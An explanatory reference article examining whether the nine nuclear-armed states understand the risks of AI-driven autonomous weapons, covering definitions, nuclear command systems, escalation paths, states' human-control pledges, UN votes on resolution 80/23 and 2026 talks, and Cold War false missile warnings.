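# Do nuclear-armed states understand the consequences of AI-driven autonomous weapons?

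## Systems, terms and what would count as understanding

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel (which has never confirmed it) and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the first five as "nuclear-weapon states"; the term "nuclear-armed states" covers all nine. All of them are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence, according to SIPRI (2025), a research institute in Stockholm that tracks the world's arsenals. Much of this AI steers drones, sorts satellite pictures or suggests targets, and has no direct connection with a warhead. It can still affect whether a nuclear war starts, because conventional and nuclear forces often share the same radars, satellites, aircraft and headquarters.

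There is dispute over how well the nine nuclear-armed governments understand the possible consequences of AI-driven autonomous weapons. Possible harms include false warnings of attack, unintended escalation, weaker human control and mistakes in combat. How these harms arise depends on where the armed forces use the software.

### Where AI enters armed forces

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried for decades, is a simple example. Because a sailor could not react to an incoming missile in time, the crew switches the gun to automatic, and it then tracks missiles by radar and fires at anything that meets the criteria the crew has set. Phalanx follows fixed rules, but newer drones can use machine learning to recognise a vehicle or a radar in a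 camera picture, which lets them search a much wider area for targets that no programmer could describe in a rule.

The United States classifies such weapons by the operator's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons, written for members of Congress, describes three categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which pursue an aircraft the pilot has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it, a safeguard that depends on how much time the operator has to intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

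These definitions come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and they are less firm than they look. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In September 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. By contrast with the Pentagon's definitions, this wording is based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, the chairman of the expert group explained, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. He added that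 a system still falls under the description if people name only a class of targets and the system chooses among them.

So the same drone could be semi-autonomous under the American definition and autonomous under the one used in Geneva, and a government could correctly deny having autonomous weapons by choosing the definition that excludes them. The American definition may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

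A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or summarises information, or proposes actions, for a person who decides; it does not carry out attacks itself. SIPRI distinguishes software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen next and software that recommends what to do. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) notes press reports from Israel's war in Gaza that a system called Lavender picked out suspected Hamas operatives and that staff served as a "rubber stamp" for its choices. Lavender counts as decision support because a human approval came between the software and the strike. If the reports are right, that approval was not much of a check, and the system was close to being an autonomous weapon. CSIS favours treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as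 a weapon system in its own right.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which leaders receive warning, decide and send orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of some 250 separate systems in the American version, on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems must make weapons available when the president orders their use and prevent accidental or unauthorised launches, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) explains, and the two requirements are in tension. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024), lists five functions: detecting and characterising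 an attack, adapting nuclear plans, holding the conference at which leaders decide, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces.

AI could be used at several of these points. Saltini's examples include software that checks sensor data for possible missile launches before officers alert their leaders. Early-warning systems and missile targeting already used rule-based programs during the Cold War. A rule-based program works well on inputs its programmers foresaw and badly on others. A deep-learning model finds its own patterns in training data, so it can handle more kinds of input, but its users cannot fully trace how it reached an answer. In a warning centre, it could also "hallucinate" a missile that does not exist or miss a real one.

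A few systems fall into more than one of these categories. Russia's Poseidon, an underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, which would make it both an autonomous weapon and part of the nuclear force.

### From a conventional strike to a nuclear decision

SIPRI uses the term "entanglement" for the sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear attacks. Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles with either kind of warhead, so an observer may not know which kind it is carrying.

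Suppose a state at war sends autonomous drones to destroy air-defence radars. Its officers have approved the class of target but let the drones choose individual radars. One radar in the area also feeds the enemy's missile-warning network. When the drones destroy it, the enemy's leaders lose part of their view of incoming missiles and must quickly judge whether this is an ordinary air campaign or preparation for a nuclear strike. The case is hypothetical, but SIPRI cites several instances in which Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar.

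This could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as so serious. In accidental escalation, the act itself is a mistake or unauthorised, as when a drone's image-recognition software misidentifies a warning radar as an air-defence radar. To the other side, both may look like a deliberate attack.

Decision-support software can also influence the same leaders without their knowing it. In a crisis, a rival might move its mobile missile launchers out of their garages. A prediction program rates the movement as preparation for an attack, an analyst puts the rating into a briefing, a general repeats it, and the head of government hears the assessment with no indication of its source. But the rival may have moved the launchers only to protect them from a strike. SIPRI applies a borrowed distinction between puzzles and mysteries: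 software is good at puzzles, such as using physics to calculate where a ballistic missile will land, but poor at mysteries, such as what a government intends.

People in the chain would often catch the error, but automation bias makes this less likely. This is the tendency to accept what a machine reports despite evidence that should raise doubt, and American Patriot missile crews experienced it in combat in 2003. SIPRI adds that knowing how the system works does not fully solve the problem, since an operator under time pressure may still be unable to check the output. Saltini also warns that officers who trust the software too little may dismiss a valid warning.

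The harm a bad report can do depends a good deal on the nuclear forces of the state that receives it. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This requires weapons that are hard to find or destroy, mainly on submarines and mobile launchers, and command links that survive. Leaders who trust their second-strike capability can wait out a doubtful warning. AI that makes hidden launchers easier to find, or guides conventional weapons to them, can weaken that trust even if no one attacks, and a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to use them early. This undermines strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build more weapons.

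This argument has limits. Finding a submarine or missile silo does not destroy it, and SIPRI expects the key retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear-armed states to survive such advances in the near term. India, Pakistan and North Korea have more cause for worry because their forces are smaller and less varied.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads arrive, which shortens the time for second thoughts. SIPRI says Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch this way within minutes. France has no such policy or capability, and China and India typically store warheads away from their launchers in peacetime, so a launch would take them longer. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require the approval of a collective body. A mistaken report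 of an attack is more dangerous when a single leader has only minutes to decide than when a collective body must approve the launch and the warheads are in storage.

### Five tests

When official texts mention understanding, they mostly mean that of the people who use a weapon. Directive 3000.09 calls for training and doctrine that let operators and commanders understand a system's functioning, capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. The chairman of the Geneva expert group said at a meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that the group's September 2026 report also rests on a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of an autonomous weapon in different circumstances. An operator could meet both standards without knowing what a strike might set off in a rival's nuclear command.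 The following five tests address that wider question. They are this reference's own, and no government has agreed to them.

1. Acknowledgement: the state acknowledges the risk.
2. Explanation: it can explain, step by step, how the harm would arise.
3. Measurement: it has measured the risk, through trials, exercises or records of use.
4. Practice: its rules and deployments reflect what it knows.
5. Recognition: its rivals know that it understands.

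A state can easily acknowledge a danger without understanding it. By SIPRI's count in June 2025, just over half of the nuclear-armed states had said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a pledge implies that there is a danger to guard against, but it does not show whether the state could describe that danger, let alone quantify it.

In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, said that AI could speed up the collection and sharing of data within NC3, and that a human must stay in the loop. Saltini records that he also called for research into cascading effects of AI models, unexpected behaviour and the indirect entry of AI into nuclear decisions. He acknowledged the risks clearly and specifically, but a commander who asks for research to understand a risk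 has not yet measured it. On the public evidence of that month, the United States therefore met the test of acknowledgement but not the test of measurement, though classified studies may have existed at the time or followed later.

The American directive is a useful example of practice because so much of it is public. It requires autonomous weapons to be tested under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and tested again after any change in how they operate, including changes caused by machine learning. Senior officials must approve covered systems before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review for "urgent military need", although a law for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the department to tell Congress about waivers. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only ranks targets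 for a human to approve would probably not be covered. Judging a state's practice therefore means looking at what it fields and which exceptions it grants, as well as its written policy.

Recognition is on the list because deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other. Saltini argues that when one state adopts AI in its nuclear forces, others may feel they have to match it, find ways to disrupt it or rewrite their doctrines. If a government tested its warning software exhaustively but kept the results secret, its rivals wouldn't know how careful it had been and would plan for the worst. A public promise isn't enough either, because outsiders have no simple way to verify human control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* points out that states do not even agree on what "human control" should mean in practice.

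A state can pass some of these tests and fail others, in no fixed order. Secret trials could give a state good measurements of a danger that it denies in public. Another state might keep machine learning out of its warning centres purely from institutional caution. It would then appear to do well on practice, even though nobody in its government could explain the reason.

### Who does the understanding

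Saying that a state "understands" something is imprecise, because a state is made up of many people who know different things. A diplomat may know the agreed wording on human control without ever having seen a failure rate. An engineer who knows the failure rate may not know that the radar in the test scenario also provides missile warning. An officer in a command post knows how crews behave at four in the morning. The leader who would have to decide may not have been told any of this.

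Knowledge about autonomous weapons is spread widely across the Pentagon, as its review procedure shows. The senior review of an autonomous weapon involves the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A working group that advises them includes the general counsel, the chief AI officer and the director of operational testing. Involving all these offices is sensible, but it also means that no single signature proves that anyone understands everything relevant to the decision.

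People outside government have some of the relevant knowledge. During a dispute with the Pentagon over access to Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which reported the remark, added that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in such a weapon. A developer has seen its models fail in ways that a military customer may not have, while the customer knows the missions and the fallback procedures, so each could be wrong about what the other knows better.

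International meetings raise the same difficulty. SIPRI brought diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, to Stockholm to work for two days on three scenarios in which military AI affects nuclear escalation. The participants could presumably now explain how such a crisis might unfold, but attendance lists don't show whether anyone who would take part in a real nuclear decision read their notes.

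Outsiders are poorly placed to judge this, for several reasons given in Saltini's brief, which the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, published in February 2025. Most information about NC3 is classified, and what governments release allows only an approximate picture. The systems also differ with each country's forces and doctrine, so knowledge of the American system is of limited use in understanding the Chinese or Russian one. States also want AI for different purposes; one may hope to make up for a weakness that another does not have.

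AI can also affect nuclear decisions from outside NC3, where people studying NC3 would not look. An intelligence platform or a conventional targeting system can feed bad data into a nuclear decision even if the nuclear system itself contains no AI. A government could therefore answer every question about its launch procedures truthfully without mentioning the relevant program. Some uses are also less dangerous than others, and a model that invents odd scenarios for a training exercise may even be helpful. Saltini would judge each case by the model's characteristics, its place in or near NC3, and the human control and backup systems around it, though outsiders can rarely see all of these.

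Her remaining reason is that no one fully understands the risks, because the technology changes faster than research on it, and some faults disappear while new ones appear. A state can therefore pass the measurement test one year and fail it the next, after a software update. This also makes a government's silence harder to interpret, because one that publishes nothing may have found nothing, or may have found something it does not want its rivals to know.

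## Government pledges and votes at the United Nations

By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said publicly, in one form or another, that people will keep control of nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them, according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows arms treaties. A year earlier, SIPRI had counted just over half. India and Russia have made new statements since then, but SIPRI counted only explicit promises about decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

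The idea goes back at least to January 2021, when the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises. The first formal pledges followed in 2022.

The table lists the main statements as the Arms Control Association quotes them, except India's statement of November 2025, which comes from UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Russian quotations are unofficial machine translations.

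| State | Date and occasion | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022, joint paper for the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| United States | October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use |
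| United States | May 2026, national report to the treaty review | "in all cases", a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" those decisions |
| United Kingdom | June 2022, defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France | 2026, national report to the treaty review | Refers back to the joint commitment of August 2022 |
| Russia | Comment on General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024 | Human control over weapons with AI is "an important constraint" |
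| Russia | 2026, national report to the treaty review | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| China | November 2024, Xi Jinping with President Joe Biden | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| China | November 2025, white paper on arms control | People take "the ultimate responsibility" and "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
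| India | November 2025, First Committee | "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" |
| India | February 2026, Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Comment on resolution 79/239 | Human control over decisions on nuclear use is a principle it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" |
| Israel | None listed | |
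| North Korea | None listed | |

The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan also endorsed the 2024 "Blueprint for Action", the outcome of a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The Blueprint repeats the formula of the August 2022 paper almost word for word.

### How far the words reach

The wordings differ mainly in how many of the steps leading to a nuclear launch they cover. Suppose software scans satellite data and reports missile launches, officers assess the report, a president decides, and a communications system carries the order to the submarines. The statement that Biden and Xi made in 2024 covers only the president's decision, so software could do all the other steps without either government breaking its word. The American, British and French formula of 2022 promises much more, because it also covers the assessment, which informs the decision, and the transmission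 of the order, which executes it. It is therefore relevant when a leader decides freely but relies on a wrong report.

The larger promise has gaps too. It covers only "critical" actions but does not define them. A program that rates a rival's launcher movements for an intelligence agency, several offices away from nuclear command, might not qualify. "Involvement" also requires little, since an officer who approves every output without checking it is involved.

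The Trump administration's report of May 2026 uses almost the same wording as the Biden administration's review of October 2022, and the Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation. But the newer report omits the words "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases". Read strictly, the older sentence requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process could satisfy the newer one. The change may only be editorial. Congress had already chosen a narrower version in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which applies "positive human actions" to executing the president's decisions and does not mention informing them.

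In its strategy of June 2022, Britain said political control would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which kept open the option of using AI in those systems. The strategy dealt with control by politicians and did not mention the officers and analysts who brief them. The joint paper filled that gap two months later.

Russia's 2026 report describes what Russia already does, including "strict oversight" by the highest military and political leaders, while most other governments promise future action. The report's "decisive" role for people would still allow machines to do much of the work short of the decision itself. The quotation is a machine translation, though, so the exact word "decisive" is weak evidence.

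China's white paper, issued a year after the joint statement with Biden, covers a wider range of weapons but is harder to interpret. "Relevant weapons systems" need not include nuclear ones, and Beijing did not specify which systems are relevant. "Ultimate responsibility" is weaker than control, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that he had no chance to stop. The stated purpose of human control is to prevent "unauthorized actions", which does not cover an authorised leader acting on a false alarm.

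One of India's two statements may be broader than the other, because "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could cover alert levels and the movement of warheads as well as their use. Neither statement covers the software used to prepare those decisions. Pakistan endorsed a principle to which, in its words, "some states have publicly committed", and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to do the same. In treaty language, that term excludes Pakistan. Taken literally, Pakistan agreed with the rule and recommended it to others. Its support for the 2024 blueprint makes its own commitment somewhat firmer.

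The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records both countries speaking in the committee's debate on nuclear weapons on 30 October 2025. North Korea's delegate objected to paragraphs in three other resolutions and defended the country's status as a nuclear power. Israel's delegate discussed three resolutions on the Middle East and the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Israel explained its position on two more on 3 November. None of these speeches mentioned AI in nuclear command. Israel has an obvious reason for silence, since a promise about how it controls its nuclear weapons would confirm that it has them. North Korea's silence is less innocent, because its 2022 nuclear law provides for automatic retaliation if an enemy attacks its command system.

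### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to rule out cases in which someone approves an attack without the time or information to judge it. Russia accepts human control as a constraint on weapons with AI and holds the human decision-maker responsible for using force. In its comment on resolution 79/239, which covers military AI generally, it also suggested several ways to exercise control. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" or "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define these terms. It opposed including predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability (whether people can find out why a system produced an answer) for the same reason.

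In October 2025, the Russian delegate extended the argument to nuclear command. He said governments had no shared understanding of human control or even of artificial intelligence, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

Russia's objection that the resolution relied on undefined concepts had merit. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. India also cited concepts that lack a common interpretation, and Switzerland, which supported the resolution, complained that it did not deal with the specifics of human control over nuclear weapons. But the objection applies equally to Russia's own language. A few months later, Russia's report to the treaty review used the phrase "decisive role" for human judgment, which nobody has defined either.

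The objection to the terms "reliability" and "predictability" is weaker than the objection to "meaningful", because engineers can measure how often a system fails under given conditions even if lawyers have not settled on a definition. If an agreement left out these terms, no party would have to tell the others what its tests had shown.

### Resolution 80/23

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on a General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command, and presented a draft to the First Committee in October. Its delegate stressed that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new body. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's original ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

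The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how AI-driven decision-making could reduce human oversight, distort the information available to decision-makers and shorten their time to respond, making accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use more likely. Another paragraph lists technical weaknesses: malfunction, exploitation by an attacker, intrusion, bias, and the "hallucinations" that can result.

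The Assembly then demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" this control and ruling out systems that start nuclear decisions autonomously. It also asked them to inform international forums about these measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the provisional agenda for the following year's session. The resolution is not legally binding. Its demand for human control is not limited to particular states, but its request to publish policies uses the treaty term "nuclear-weapon states" and so applies only to the five states that the treaty recognizes as such.

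The resolution asks for two things beyond the existing pledges. The first is control over the whole system, whereas the pledges mostly concern decisions. The second is "operationalizing", which means explaining how a government keeps its promise, in as much detail as secrecy allows. None of the statements in the table above gives such an explanation.

The committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, on 31 October 2025, according to the UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

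France delivered a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. In three sentences on AI, the governments said that they could not support the resolution and that it did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and they repeated their 2022 commitment. Their criticism has some basis, because the preamble mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and omits the possibility that software might make warning systems more accurate or otherwise lower the danger of war.

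Several other governments made the same complaint but voted differently. Australia wanted more on AI's opportunities, including in reducing nuclear risk, but voted yes because it thought the resolution sent a useful signal about human control. Switzerland also voted yes. Japan abstained, citing the balance between risks and opportunities. India also abstained because it thought AI might improve nuclear command and didn't want to stigmatise a whole technology. Governments with this complaint voted yes, voted no and abstained, so it can hardly be the full reason the United States, Britain and France voted no.

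Russia gave different reasons. Its delegate called the initiative premature and objected to separating nuclear AI from the wider question of strategic stability. He argued that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any such discussion because the matter is extremely sensitive.

China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Pakistan, unusually, thought that the resolution missed risks outside nuclear command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose about them. The first complaint shows some grasp of the problem, since bad data from outside nuclear command can also reach a nuclear decision.

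### The American change of vote

The General Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons each year since 2023, and on military AI more broadly since 2024. The United States supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons. Austria introduced that resolution with 43 other states, and it passed in committee by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). In 2025 the United States voted against the resolutions on both subjects.

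The next table compares the nine states. The 2025 results for whole resolutions are from the plenary session of 1 December. They come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), except for the abstentions on nuclear command, which come from RSIS. The column on AI's faults gives the committee vote on the paragraph about technical weaknesses. The "no" votes and abstentions of 2023 come from Computer Weekly. A dash means that the state either voted yes or did not vote.

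| State | AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Paragraph on AI's faults, 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Autonomous weapons, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | – | Abstained | Abstained |
| France | No | No | – | – | – |
| United Kingdom | No | No | – | – | – |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | – | – | No |
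| Pakistan | Abstained | Yes | – | – | – |
| Israel | No | No | No | No | Abstained |
| North Korea | No | Abstained | No | No | Abstained |

The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons made different requests each year. In 2023 the sponsors wanted states to recognise an urgent problem and had the secretary-general collect their views. In 2024 the Assembly created a new forum for discussion, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The 2025 resolution, which passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". A government could have accepted the 2023 request but objected to the one made in 2025.

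The American vote against the 2025 resolution on military AI is more telling because the resolution called for very little. Its main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, the Dutch delegate said when introducing it, according to UN Transcripts. It passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, and only Burundi and the four nuclear-armed states in the table voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* described this resolution and the one on nuclear command as pioneering efforts by UN members to "better comprehend the consequences" of using AI for military purposes. The United States and Russia therefore voted against talks intended partly to improve understanding of those consequences.

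Britain and France voted against the resolution on nuclear command but did not vote against or abstain on the other two. They seem content for the United Nations to discuss AI in war as long as the discussion excludes their nuclear forces.

### The talks of 2026

The United States, Russia and France wrote the reports quoted above for the spring 2026 review meeting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's parties. The meeting ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The parties agreed on no final document that could have put the pledges in common wording, so the pledges remained in separate national papers.

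In October the First Committee returned to military AI. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets in combat and warned about doing so without human control. The United States argued that the UN is not the right setting for discussing "superintelligence" in the military domain. The word here means AI in general, because an executive order of September 2026 told American agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

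The nuclear command item from resolution 80/23 was due to come up at the same session, but it is unclear what happened to it. In the autumn, 163 states supported the resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support was similar in earlier years.

Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the conventional weapons convention, produced a contentious agreement on basic elements in September 2026. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said the United States, Russia and their allies had tried to water it down, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, the parties to the convention agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the parties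 left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The convention works by consensus, so either country could have blocked the decision. Both allowed it, less than a year after voting against the General Assembly's resolution on the same subject. They can still veto any text negotiated under the convention, a power they do not have in the General Assembly. However, the convention deals with conventional weapons, so such a text would probably not govern nuclear warning or command software.

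The states that had joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference in New York on 4 December by calling for nuclear weapons to be kept under human control because of the risks of AI. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* put the number of states at 75. The nuclear powers did not attend.

### Ignorance or refusal

A government might vote against a resolution like 80/23 because it does not understand the danger, or because it understands the danger well but objects to the forum or to limits on its own forces. The voting record helps distinguish these reasons for some states but is nearly useless for others.

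The best evidence that nuclear-armed states do not understand the risks is the vote on the paragraph about AI's technical faults. Five of them opposed the statement that AI can malfunction, mislead and hallucinate, with possibly catastrophic results in nuclear command. But a government could understand the risks and still object to the wording, as Switzerland did. It supported the resolution but abstained on this paragraph, because it thought the wording mixed the dangers of AI with those of digital systems in general, and might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The five opponents may have had similar objections, but neither the joint Western explanation nor the Russian speech before the vote addressed the paragraph.

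For the United States, Britain and France, refusal is still the more likely explanation. When they rejected the resolution, they repeated a 2022 promise that covers the information reaching a leader as well as the decision. They would have had little reason to make that promise if they saw no danger in machine-made information. All three also voted against the separate paragraph that only put the subject on the next year's agenda, which a complaint about balance does not explain. RSIS suspects that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a nonbinding text from creating expectations about their conduct. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, also attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

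The American record since 2023 also suggests that votes at the United Nations are a poor measure of understanding. The United States changed its vote in 2025 because a new administration had a different attitude to the United Nations and the texts had become more demanding, not because the officials who run its weapons programs had forgotten the risks of autonomous weapons. Six months later, in May 2026, the same administration renewed the human-in-the-loop pledge. India's record likewise does not show that it came to understand autonomous weapons between 2023, when it voted "no", and 2025.

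Russia explicitly objected to the forum and demanded talks among nuclear-armed states. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. This makes Russia's demand less convincing, though other states are also responsible for the lack of talks.

The votes reveal very little about what Israel and North Korea understand. North Korea abstained on the technical paragraph and on the agenda item, then voted against the resolution as a whole, so it presumably objected to some other part. That may have been the demand for human control, given North Korea's law on automatic retaliation, but this is a guess. Israel voted no every time and gave no public reason in the two debates.

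Refusing a constraint is weak evidence of understanding. A foreign ministry can defend its country's freedom of action, or copy the 2022 formula into a new report, without consulting an engineer. By the tests set out earlier, the seven states that have made statements have acknowledged a danger, some more clearly than others. The resolution's preamble also explains how the harm might come about, but the states that drafted it have no nuclear weapons, and the governments that rejected the resolution did not include their own explanation of the harm when they gave their reasons. None of the seven has supported its pledge with a measurement. This would be hard even for a willing government, partly because, as RSIS points out, there is little data from real nuclear crises on which to train or test such software, and a system that performs well in simulations may struggle in actual operations.

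The votes also affect what rivals believe. A military planner in Beijing has to decide whether the American pledge of May 2026 or the American vote of December 2025 better predicts what American forces will do. The resolution would have had Washington publish how it keeps the pledge, information the planner lacks.

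## False missile warnings from 1979 to 1995

The best public evidence on how warning systems fail predates the pledges of human control by decades. Between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian systems gave several false warnings of attack, and the United States has since declassified many of its papers on them. The systems were rule-based, but their officers had to decide within minutes whether a reported attack was real, a task that AI may now help with.

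The American warning system of 1979 used satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and ground radars to track the missiles some minutes later. The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of radar also reported directly to all four posts.

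Duty officers discussed doubtful reports in a "missile display conference". If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers, and a "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

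### Test data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack because simulated data for testing its new computers had got into the live display. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) treats that story as a distortion. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

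Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a report to President Jimmy Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and that radars had found none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles shown on NORAD's display. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. NORAD had meanwhile sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without Carter aboard.

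According to a later document release by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. If this and the earlier account are both right, NORAD, the command responsible for recognising an attack, still believed one was happening after others had dismissed the warning. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told him he had been a minute away from calling Carter when an aide rang to say that other warning systems had reported nothing.

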